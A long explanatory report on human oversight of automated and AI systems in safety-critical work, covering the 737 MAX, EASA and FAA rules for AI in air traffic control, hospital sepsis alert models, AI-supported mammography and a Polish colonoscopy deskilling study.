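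The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer relies on an untested assumption about people. The aircraft had conventional (non-AI) software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. On two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, a false reading from a single sensor activated MCAS repeatedly. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

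Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the nose-down movement in a simulator. But it had not simulated the sensor fault that caused the movement, the US National Transportation Safety Board pointed out in 2019. That fault also set off several other alerts, and the real crews had to make sense of all of them at once. A provider could make the same mistake with a conflict adviser by testing whether controllers notice a bad recommendation when everything else is working normally. If a frozen radar feed is the likely cause of bad recommendations, the test should include a frozen feed.

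### The American approach

The FAA has published a roadmap for AI safety assurance (2024) rather than draft rules like EASA's. The FAA plans to work within existing aviation safety requirements, begin with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. Like EASA, it distinguishes AI that finishes learning before use from AI that continues to learn afterwards. The FAA sat on EASA's rulemaking group, which may explain the similarity.

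EASA and the FAA differ more in how they describe the relationship between people and software. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and, at Level 2B, of collaboration. The FAA roadmap warns against personifying AI and treats it as a tool for which people remain responsible. This wording could affect design, because engineers who think of an agent as a colleague may give it a conversational voice and let it negotiate. That might help a controller follow the agent's plan, but it might also lead the controller to assume that the agent has a colleague's common sense. The same assumption was the weakness of testing an agent with a trainee's examination.

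The FAA also has older human factors guidance for automation in general, which includes requirements that a system keep users informed of what it is doing, tell them when it fails and let them override it. These requirements apply equally to trained models, but they do not specify how much evidence a developer needs about a model's data. EASA has addressed that in more detail.

The United States has moved faster than Europe in practice. SMART is in use across the country, though lawmakers are still asking for its test results. Europe has a long list of questions for developers but no binding answers yet. Many of the same questions apply in the United States. EASA suggests that authorities ask what a system should not be used for, whether the tests covered abnormal conditions and whether the human role is realistic, and an American facility manager could use the answers today.

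### Objections and EASA's replies

Developers complain that the requirements are too general to work from. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), researchers at the German Aerospace Center object that EASA makes the operational domain central to its framework but gives developers no further guidance on how to define one, and they propose their own method. EASA presents its 2024 concept paper as a first set of objectives rather than detailed guidance, and expects industry standards and the second proposal to fill some of the gaps.

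A rule written around one kind of model could soon be out of date, so general wording has an advantage, but somebody eventually has to turn it into a test. For example, "The controller must be able to intervene" could become a requirement that, with the sector at full capacity, 19 out of 20 controllers stop an unsafe clearance before the pilot acts on it. Developers can design for that figure and inspectors can check it. Until EASA or a standards body chooses such figures, each developer has to guess how much evidence will be enough, and inspectors may disagree.

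A related complaint is about cost. Lawmakers conceded in the Omnibus that complying with the AI Act as a whole had become a heavier burden than expected. EASA replies that the effort should be proportionate to the risk, so that low-risk uses can advance faster. It suggests that approved organisations may not need separate approval for software they use as a tool in their own work if someone fully and independently verifies the output. This saves money only if verification costs less than approval. It also gives organisations a reason to describe a quick look as full verification, so inspectors would need to see how the checking is done.

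The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, has the opposite objection. It told Halldale that humans must remain "the sole decision-making authority" and warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work, as Level 2 does. EASA responds that it will initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and will not allow systems to learn in operation.

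Pilots already have to obey TCAS, so the association's position is in one respect stricter than its members' current practice. But TCAS has a narrow, well-tested task, whereas a Level 2 agent would make routine decisions all day. The comparison supports giving a machine authority over a specific task once there is a lot of evidence that it does that task well, which is closer to EASA's position than to accepting AI decisions in general.

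The pilots also want the data they generate protected from use in punishment and from commercial use by manufacturers. This could conflict with the monitoring that EASA wants, because to find out whether crews catch bad advice, a developer has to record what they do. But protection could also improve the monitoring. Without it, controllers might accept advice to avoid blame, and the records would then show high acceptance and few problems.

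The most serious doubt is whether human oversight will become a formality. Suppose a Level 2 agent issues 20 clearances in a busy five minutes, and a controller needs 20 seconds to check each one properly. Checking them all would take 400 seconds, but five minutes is only 300. At least five clearances would go out without a proper check, even if the controller did nothing else, and the provider could still truthfully state that a qualified person supervised the agent throughout.

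EASA accepts the point in principle. In its paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities, it writes that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and that the role must be clear and workable, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover. The effect of this requirement depends on what happens when a role turns out to be unworkable. In the example, an inspector could limit the agent to 15 clearances in five minutes, or have it ask for help only with the difficult ones. The second option would need separate evidence that the agent can tell which clearances are difficult. If neither worked, the provider would have to keep the software at Level 1 and might lose most of the savings that justified buying it.

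## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Staff in many American hospitals already get more automatic sepsis warnings than they can check properly. An air traffic controller supervising a fast AI agent would have the same difficulty. Sepsis, an organ-damaging response to infection, accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the United States, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The paper also cites research that associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4 per cent increase in mortality.

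Treatment starts with antibiotics and fluids, which any hospital can give. Recognising who needs them is harder, because fever and a fast heartbeat are common in other illnesses, as CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* points out. Doctors can't give strong antibiotics to everyone with a fever, since the drugs have side effects and overuse breeds resistant bacteria.

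A sepsis model calculates a risk score from data in a patient's electronic record, including age, diagnoses, blood tests, temperature and pulse, and updates the score as new data arrive. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, staff get an alert. A lower threshold catches more patients with sepsis but produces more false alarms.

### The Epic Sepsis Model and the arithmetic of false alarms

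Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. They counted a patient as flagged if the model's score reached 6.

Sepsis occurred in 6.6 per cent of the stays (the prevalence). The model flagged 33 per cent of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and left unflagged 83 per cent of those without it (its specificity). In total it flagged 18 per cent of stays. Per 1,000 stays, that gives:

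| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are true is called the positive predictive value (PPV):

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, the share of alerts that were correct was (0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934), or 12 per cent, so about seven of every eight were false.

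The main reason is that patients without sepsis outnumbered those with it by 14 to one, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them produced far more false alerts than true ones. Even if the model had caught all 66 septic patients with the same specificity, 159 of its 225 alerts would have been false. A hospital could raise the share of true alerts by choosing whom to monitor. In a group where 20 per cent of patients had sepsis, a third of the alerts would be true at the model's actual sensitivity and specificity.

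A correct alert is useful only if it reaches staff before they have acted. Of the 22 septic patients the model flagged per 1,000 stays, only about five had not received antibiotics in time, so at best one alert in 38 was useful. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60 per cent of the septic patients the model missed.

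Later research at the University of Michigan suggested that the model was partly detecting doctors' suspicions of sepsis. When researchers used only the scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, the model gave higher risk scores to just 53 per cent of the patients who developed sepsis, according to the university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors* (2024).

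Epic disputed the 2021 results, objecting that the researchers had set a low alert threshold (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would then have missed more septic patients than the two-thirds it already missed. The two sides also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied on billing codes, which the Michigan team considered too imprecise (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). Changing the definition changes which alerts count as true, so a hospital cannot compare two published accuracy figures without checking how each team defined sepsis.

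People who receive many false alarms start to ignore them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026), which attributes this to workload as well as the model. If Michigan's staff had responded to a random 13 per cent of alerts, they would have reached about three of the 22 septic patients flagged in every 1,000 stays.

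Doctors may have reasons other than carelessness for ignoring alerts. If each check takes five minutes (an invented figure), 181 alerts take 15 hours, or about three hours for each patient who had not received timely antibiotics. A hospital might well consider that time well spent, but a doctor with several sick patients may not have it. Doctors also have less chance to learn which alerts to dismiss than controllers have to learn which conflict warnings are spurious, because a patient's course may stay unclear for days.

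### Duke's nurses and the work of getting doctors to act

Staff at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had already learned to dismiss pop-up sepsis alerts from a simpler system because there were so many, as *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes. In 2016 the hospital brought together clinicians, statisticians and engineers to build a replacement, Sepsis Watch, which went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

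The team trained a deep learning model on 42,000 hospital stays to predict whether a patient would meet Duke's definition of sepsis within four hours. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* reports that more than 20 per cent of adults admitted through the emergency department developed sepsis by that definition, a favourable prevalence for such a model.

The largest difference from Epic's model was who received the alert. Duke assigned nurses from its rapid response team, who normally help with patients whose condition is suddenly getting worse, to monitor the Sepsis Watch list. A nurse reviewed each flagged patient's record and phoned the responsible emergency doctor, who decided whether to treat for sepsis. The nurse then followed up on the treatment. Instead of seeing another pop-up, the doctor heard from a colleague who had time to check the alert and could answer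 questions.

The workload was manageable. During the first six months, an average of 14 patients a day met the sepsis criteria and seven were at high risk, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. Even a separate call for each patient would have averaged less than one call an hour.

The calls were delicate because a nurse who had not seen the patient was telling a doctor that the patient might have sepsis, which cut across the usual hierarchy. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, calls the nurses' handling of this repair work, because the new tool had disrupted established relationships and ways of passing on information. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* explains that nurses timed their calls using what they knew about the emergency team's schedules. If a patient's risk rises five minutes before the doctors change shifts, a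 nurse who calls at once may reach someone who is about to leave, while one who waits 10 minutes may reach the doctor who will give the treatment, and the software does not determine which is better.

Duke also had to write new communication protocols and training materials and deal with workplace politics, according to PS News (2023). For this reason, *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes Sepsis Watch as a socio-technical system. The paper puts more weight on building relationships with staff and respecting their judgement than on explaining the model's predictions. The nurse's call made this easier, because the nurse could point to a falling blood pressure in the record even though nobody could say exactly why the model had produced its score.

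There is much less evidence that Sepsis Watch improved patients' health than there is about how people used it. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the system's introduction. *Exploring the Potentials* credits the system with better compliance with treatment standards, but its figures (62 per cent of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, for example) date from before the launch. Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 visits to the four emergency departments of another health system, Summa Health. Such a test can show whether the model's predictions are accurate for other patients, but not whether Summa's doctors would take a nurse's call.

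### TREWS and the difference between prompt and late responses

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) with sustained input from nurses and intensive care doctors. At one 285-bed hospital, TREWS replaced a pop-up that had appeared whenever a patient met a fixed set of criteria, according to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*. A clinician evaluates each TREWS alert in the patient's record and confirms it if sepsis seems likely. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* reports that clinicians evaluated 89 per cent of alerts and confirmed 38 per cent.

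The main evidence that TREWS saves lives comes from a 2022 study by Adams, Henry and colleagues. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients in five hospitals, and the study analysed the 6,877 patients with sepsis who were flagged before they received antibiotics, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. The researchers compared patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with the rest. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients with early confirmation, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. These figures imply mortality of about 14.3 per cent with early confirmation and 17.6 per cent without it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients whose alerts were confirmed early.

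The researchers did not randomly assign clinicians to respond early or late, so the two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, patients whose alerts went unanswered for more than three hours may have had smaller or overstretched care teams, which could have harmed them with or without an alert.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose 14 per cent of septic patients die on quiet shifts and 20 per cent on busy ones, whether or not clinicians respond promptly. Each kind of shift has 1,000 patients, and clinicians respond promptly to 800 on the quiet shifts and 400 on the busy ones.

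| | Quiet shifts | Busy shifts | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt response | 800 patients | 400 patients | 112 + 80 = 192 | 16.0% |
| Late response | 200 patients | 600 patients | 28 + 120 = 148 | 18.5% |

In this example, prompt responses seem to cut mortality by 2.5 percentage points but save nobody. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, which should have removed some of this bias, but hospital records contain little information about how busy a team was at a given time. If clinicians confirm alerts fastest for the patients who look sickest, the comparison would instead understate the benefit.

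A more basic limit is that the comparison cannot show what TREWS itself adds, because every patient in both groups had an alert from it. The difference in deaths is an estimate of the effect of a prompt human response once TREWS has flagged a patient. To measure what the software adds, researchers would need to compare these patients with similar ones treated without it, including some whose sepsis a doctor would have recognised just as early.

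### Epic's second version

Epic released a new version of its model in 2022. The original used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat could raise the score. The new version addresses such problems, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still had the original.

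Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated the new version in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. They also ran the old version silently on the same patients, and the new one did better at all four. The area under the curve was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

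False alarms remain common. To compare the systems, the researchers set each system's threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases. Approximate counts per 1,000 encounters for two of the systems are below, along with the 2021 results.

| Model and place | Alerts | True | False | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, Michigan, 2018–19 | 181 | 22 | 159 | 44 |
| New version, Michigan, 2024–25 | 190 | 25 | 165 | 16 |
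| New version, MetroHealth, 2023–24 | 54 | 11 | 43 | 7 |

The studies in the first two rows defined sepsis differently, so their results are not strictly comparable. But they show that a hospital can get a much better model and still have seven false alerts for every true one. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, had about a quarter as many false alerts as Michigan. Its patients more often had sepsis when they arrived, and Wong and colleagues think the model detects that more easily than sepsis that develops in hospital.

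The counts leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before their blood count was complete, because Epic considers the scores unreliable at that point. At Michigan these patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. A faster laboratory could reduce that share without any change to the model.

Hospitals can reduce repeated alerts by silencing them for eight hours after the first. Wong and colleagues found that this cut the total considerably but could not make an alert more likely to be true. They recommend that hospitals also have bedside nurses, or staff in team meetings, sort the true alerts from the false, much as Duke had done. Another 2026 evaluation of the new version, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar ratio, six false alerts for each true one.

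### FDA clearance for the successor to TREWS

On 30 April 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the sepsis software developed at Johns Hopkins and sold by Bayesian Health. The company calls it the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. An earlier cleared product, Sepsis ImmunoScore, makes a single prediction after a doctor has suspected sepsis and ordered a blood culture.

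The FDA (2026) summary describes a test on 7,732 hospital encounters, 233 of them with sepsis. The software flagged 185 of the 233, a sensitivity of 79.4 per cent. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval was 74.2 per cent, which missed the company's advance target of more than 80 per cent. The software met its specificity target. The FDA cleared it based on its overall performance, as "substantially equivalent" to ImmunoScore.

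Of the 1,895 flags in the test, 11.7 per cent were correct, close to the 12 per cent for Epic's old model. But the FDA's 11.7 per cent figure counts every flag, including repeats, in a population where only 3 per cent had sepsis. About 19 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and the software caught a far larger share of sepsis cases than Epic's old model had at Michigan.

The clearance study measured accuracy and did not test whether patients lived longer. For evidence on mortality, Bayesian Health cites the 2022 research and states that patients are 18 per cent less likely to die when clinicians act on alerts in time. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *FDA Approves AI System for Early Sepsis Detection, Reducing Mortality* (2026), omits the condition that clinicians act in time and credits the system with "reducing sepsis mortality by nearly 20%".

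The FDA summary also mentions usability tests and a plan to monitor performance after sale, but neither requires a hospital to have a nurse free to answer the flags. In September, Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, approved an add-on payment for the device, according to Bayesian Health (2026). The payment gives hospitals a financial reason to use the software, but they still have to find staff to answer the flags.

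### What the randomised trials tested

Randomised trials avoid the problem of busy and quiet shifts, and their results are mixed. In one American emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 598 patients with sepsis to standard care or to a warning flag in the record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support* reports that the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the combination and 3.0 hours with standard care, and that patients in the combination group spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial is good evidence for the combination, but the pharmacist may have been the important part, because someone who prepares antibiotics learned immediately that a patient might need them.

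A trial in a Thai hospital, covered in the same review, found a smaller gain. A machine learning alert reduced the median time from 50 to 46 minutes. Staff there already treated patients quickly, so there was less delay to remove.

Another 2026 review, *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, includes two randomised trials of machine learning alerts. The alerts reduced deaths in the trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues, but had no material effect on the sepsis outcomes measured in the trial by Scott and colleagues.

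One of the largest trials, *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, introduced a simple alert on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alert used a short checklist of breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, without machine learning. Screening reduced deaths in hospital within 90 days, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024), and staff were more likely to test patients' blood and order fluids after an alert. A crude rule can evidently help if people act on it. The trial compared the checklist with no screening, so it doesn't show whether a better model would have saved more lives.

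Hospitals can also use AI to improve how doctors treat sepsis, instead of to detect it. In *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (2026), software reviewed how doctors had treated sepsis, and researchers gave feedback to randomly chosen doctors. Those doctors complied better with a national treatment measure, but mortality did not differ significantly. Much of the improvement was in compliance with a requirement about fluids, which depends partly on how doctors document their decisions.

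### Dividing the credit between the model and the organisation

The accuracy of an alert depends mostly on the model. The clearest evidence is Wong and colleagues' comparison of the two versions of Epic's model on the same patients, because the staff and the hospital could not explain the difference in accuracy. Even this measurement depended partly on clinicians, since a patient counted as septic only if a clinician had ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompted a doctor to order both for a patient who did not need them, the patient could be recorded as having sepsis and the alert as a correct prediction.

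Timely treatment also depends on the organisation. At the University of California San Diego, a deep learning model called COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses in two emergency departments. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that patients got antibiotics sooner in the roughly 55 per cent of cases where a nurse recorded telling a doctor about the concern. The in-hospital death rate from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the launch.

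Sepsis deaths have fallen by similar amounts without AI. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis*, a 2026 review of standard treatment plans, found that the hospital death rate fell by 2.4 percentage points after the plans were introduced. The improvement came mainly from studies that looked back at old records. Neither the prospective studies nor the one randomised trial found lower mortality. The reviewers think sepsis care was probably improving anyway. In a before-and-after study of an AI alert, the same trend could easily look like an effect of the software.

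Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a pooled analysis of 22 studies in which alert systems were associated with 19 per cent lower mortality, and argues that hospitals should judge alerts by whether they change care safely. That is the right test for a hospital deciding what to buy, but it does not show how much of the improvement is due to the alert itself, because hospitals usually introduce alerts together with training, new duties and extra attention to sepsis.

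Epic's upgrade offered an unusual chance to study the model separately from the clinical workflow, because the four health systems changed the model behind their alerts and left the rest of the workflow alone. Comparing deaths before and after the upgrade would have come closer to isolating the model's effect, but Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths. Long-term trends could have affected such a comparison too.

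A cleaner experiment would randomly assign wards to one of four arrangements: neither alerts nor extra nurses, alerts alone, extra nurses alone, or both. Suppose that 18 per cent of septic patients die with neither, 18 per cent with alerts alone, 17 per cent with extra nurses alone and 15 per cent with both. The alerts would then save two in every 100 septic patients on wards with extra nurses to act on them, and none on wards without. Because the model's contribution would depend on staffing, no single figure could describe it.

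Such a trial would have to be very large. Researchers would need about 5,300 septic patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 17 and 15 per cent. If sepsis occurred in 3.3 per cent of encounters, as in Wong and colleagues' study, a trial with four groups would need roughly 640,000 encounters, and more if whole wards were randomised. Hospitals that already rely on an alert may also refuse to switch it off.

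The University of Maryland's hospitals are running a trial of about a quarter that size. It started in February 2026 and will test two scores, one for sepsis and one for general deterioration, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UMMS Sepsis Early Prediction Score (SEPSys) and RESCUE Score Combined Clinical Trial*. The trial record on Syfrah (2025) lists December 2027 as the estimated completion date for the main measurements. The design can separate the effects of the two scores, but it does not vary the responding nurses or doctors independently of the scores.

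## AI in breast screening and colonoscopy

Researchers can measure AI's effect more cleanly in breast screening than in sepsis alerts because they can randomly assign each woman to screening with or without it. In MASAI, a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, one radiologist helped by AI did most of the work that normally takes two. A smaller study of colonoscopies in Poland raised the concern that doctors who regularly work with AI may find less when it is switched off.

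### One radiologist or two

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish programme. In the trial's AI group, software called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that scored 10. According to *Artificial intelligence supported screen reading*, an early report on the trial, the radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or higher.

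An invented example shows why this might work. Suppose eight women in 1,000 have cancer, and seven of the eight are among the 120 with the highest scores. Second readers would have to read the other 880 mammograms to find at most one cancer that the first reader had missed.

Radiologists reading alone might have missed more cancers. According to Healthcare in Europe, the researchers therefore decided in advance that the AI group's detection rate had to stay above three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with five in the existing programme. After the first 80,033 women, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning.

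The figures for the whole trial come mainly from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The detection rates and the 44 per cent cut in reading workload come from the position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
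|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Healthy women called back (false positives) | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings per 1,000 women, from the 44 per cent cut | about 1,120 | 2,000 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are an important test because they include cancers that the radiologists missed. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* states that AI reduced them by 12 per cent, but the confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more, so the trial does not establish a reduction. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, and the upper end of that interval is just within the 20 per cent increase that the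 researchers had agreed to accept.

The rates in the table imply that radiologists found about 75 more cancers at screening in the AI group, but that only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups nearly the same number of cancers. Unless this gap is due to chance, the other 60 or so would have surfaced at a later screening or never caused any harm. According to the position paper, overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm) is unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening could help settle this, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the AI group if AI found the extra ones early.

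Much of the result depends on how Sweden runs its screening. The saving came from removing a second reading, so a clinic where one radiologist already reads alone would not save any work this way. Swedish women return every 18 months to two years, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In Britain, which invites women every three years, a missed cancer would have longer to grow. In the trial, a radiologist also read every mammogram, and two read those with the highest scores, so it is not evidence for letting software dismiss low-risk mammograms by itself. A score of 10 also has to mean the same thing after a software update. If an update gave some cancers a 9 instead, they would unintentionally lose their second reader.

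### When the AI is wrong

In this arrangement, if a woman's cancer gets a low score, only one reader examines her images, and that reader can see the score. Experiments with wrong suggestions give some idea of how much this matters.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI. The first 10 ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans with and without AI. On some scans the AI had marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there.

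| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Scans called normal without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it protected readers fully only in the aneurysm experiment, where each group had just three readers. Dratsch and colleagues attached a suggestion to every mammogram, so their figures don't show how many of the 12 the radiologists would have got wrong unaided. A wrong rating also doesn't always mean a missed cancer.

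Experience gives readers less protection when the AI fails to mark a cancer. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested 10 readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases unaided, then again with AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent unaided to 39 per cent with AI. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second with AI.

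The same readers did better with the AI on 14 healthy women whom it had wrongly flagged, clearing 39 per cent of them compared with 21 per cent unaided. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, a normal mammogram on which the software had put three marks, none with a suspicion score above 35 per cent. Six of the 10 readers marked something suspicious when they worked unaided, but only two did with the AI, so the low scores may have reassured them. Experts can examine a marked spot and reject it, but they have no mark to check when the AI misses something.

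These results don't contradict MASAI. The British test set contained far more AI mistakes than ordinary screening would, because the researchers wanted to study them, whereas MASAI measured the benefits and the harm together. Suppose AI raises readers' sensitivity by 10 percentage points on the cancers it marks (an invented figure) and lowers it by 32 points on those it misses, as in the British test. If the AI misses 10 cancers in 100, readers find nine more of the marked ones and about three fewer of the others. If it misses 30, they find seven more of the marked ones and nearly 10 fewer of the others. Readers would find fewer cancers with AI than without it if the AI missed more than about 24 per cent.

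A developer could reduce the misses by having the software mark more areas, but more marks make reading slower. In the British test, the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Cutting the number of readings by 44 per cent may therefore cut the hours spent reading by less than that.

AI advice can also change how doctors manage a patient without changing how they read the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates on Clinical Decision-Making* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists received some misleading risk estimates. In 19 per cent of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. An audit that checked only their image ratings would have missed those errors.

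ScreenTrustCAD, an earlier study by Dembrower and colleagues, avoided the problem by hiding the AI's result from the radiologists. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the software acted as an independent third reader. It could send a case to the meeting where radiologists discuss doubtful mammograms, even if neither of them had picked it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this worked better than conventional reading. The radiologists' judgement stays independent, but they have to do all the readings that MASAI's approach would have saved them.

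### The Polish colonoscopy study

During a colonoscopy, a doctor can find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one. A higher rate is associated with better protection against cancer. AI can mark possible growths on the live video, and across 20 randomised trials it raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points.

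*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres installed it in late 2021. The centres had installed it for a trial that switched it on or off according to the date. The study covered the three months before installation and the AI-off days in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

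The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. The published counts also give the rate at each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, on AI-off days | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
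| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

The two centres with the highest rates fell furthest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Without Centre 3, the overall rate falls from 24.7 to 20.2 per cent, and the difference is no longer statistically significant in a simple test (p is about 0.08). Dropping the most extreme centre will weaken almost any result, but this one depends heavily on Centre 3's high rate in the autumn.

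Workload is a more serious rival explanation. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may inspect the bowel less carefully. They do most of the inspection while withdrawing the instrument, but the researchers had no record of how long this took, so they could not use it to check whether the doctors hurried.

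If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have paid less attention after getting used to a machine that pointed things out, in which case "deskilling" may be the wrong word. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to change much over a few months for reasons other than AI. Their experience also makes it hard to believe that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. An earlier experiment by Troya and colleagues found that doctors moved their eyes less over the screen when they used AI. A lapse of attention might be quicker to reverse than a lost skill, and would need a different remedy.

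Several doctors wrote to the journal about the study, and Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in December 2025 that their work was meant to generate hypotheses, and that the field needed trials to find out "whether this effect is genuine". They also repeated a warning that the earlier randomised trials of AI overstated its benefit if working with AI lowered doctors' unaided detection in those trials too. The Polish doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was installed. After installation, they found them in 25.3 per cent of patients on days with AI and 22.4 per cent on days without it. AI therefore seems to add almost three percentage points when judged against the days without it, but nothing when judged against the period before installation.

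### Later studies in Norway and Japan

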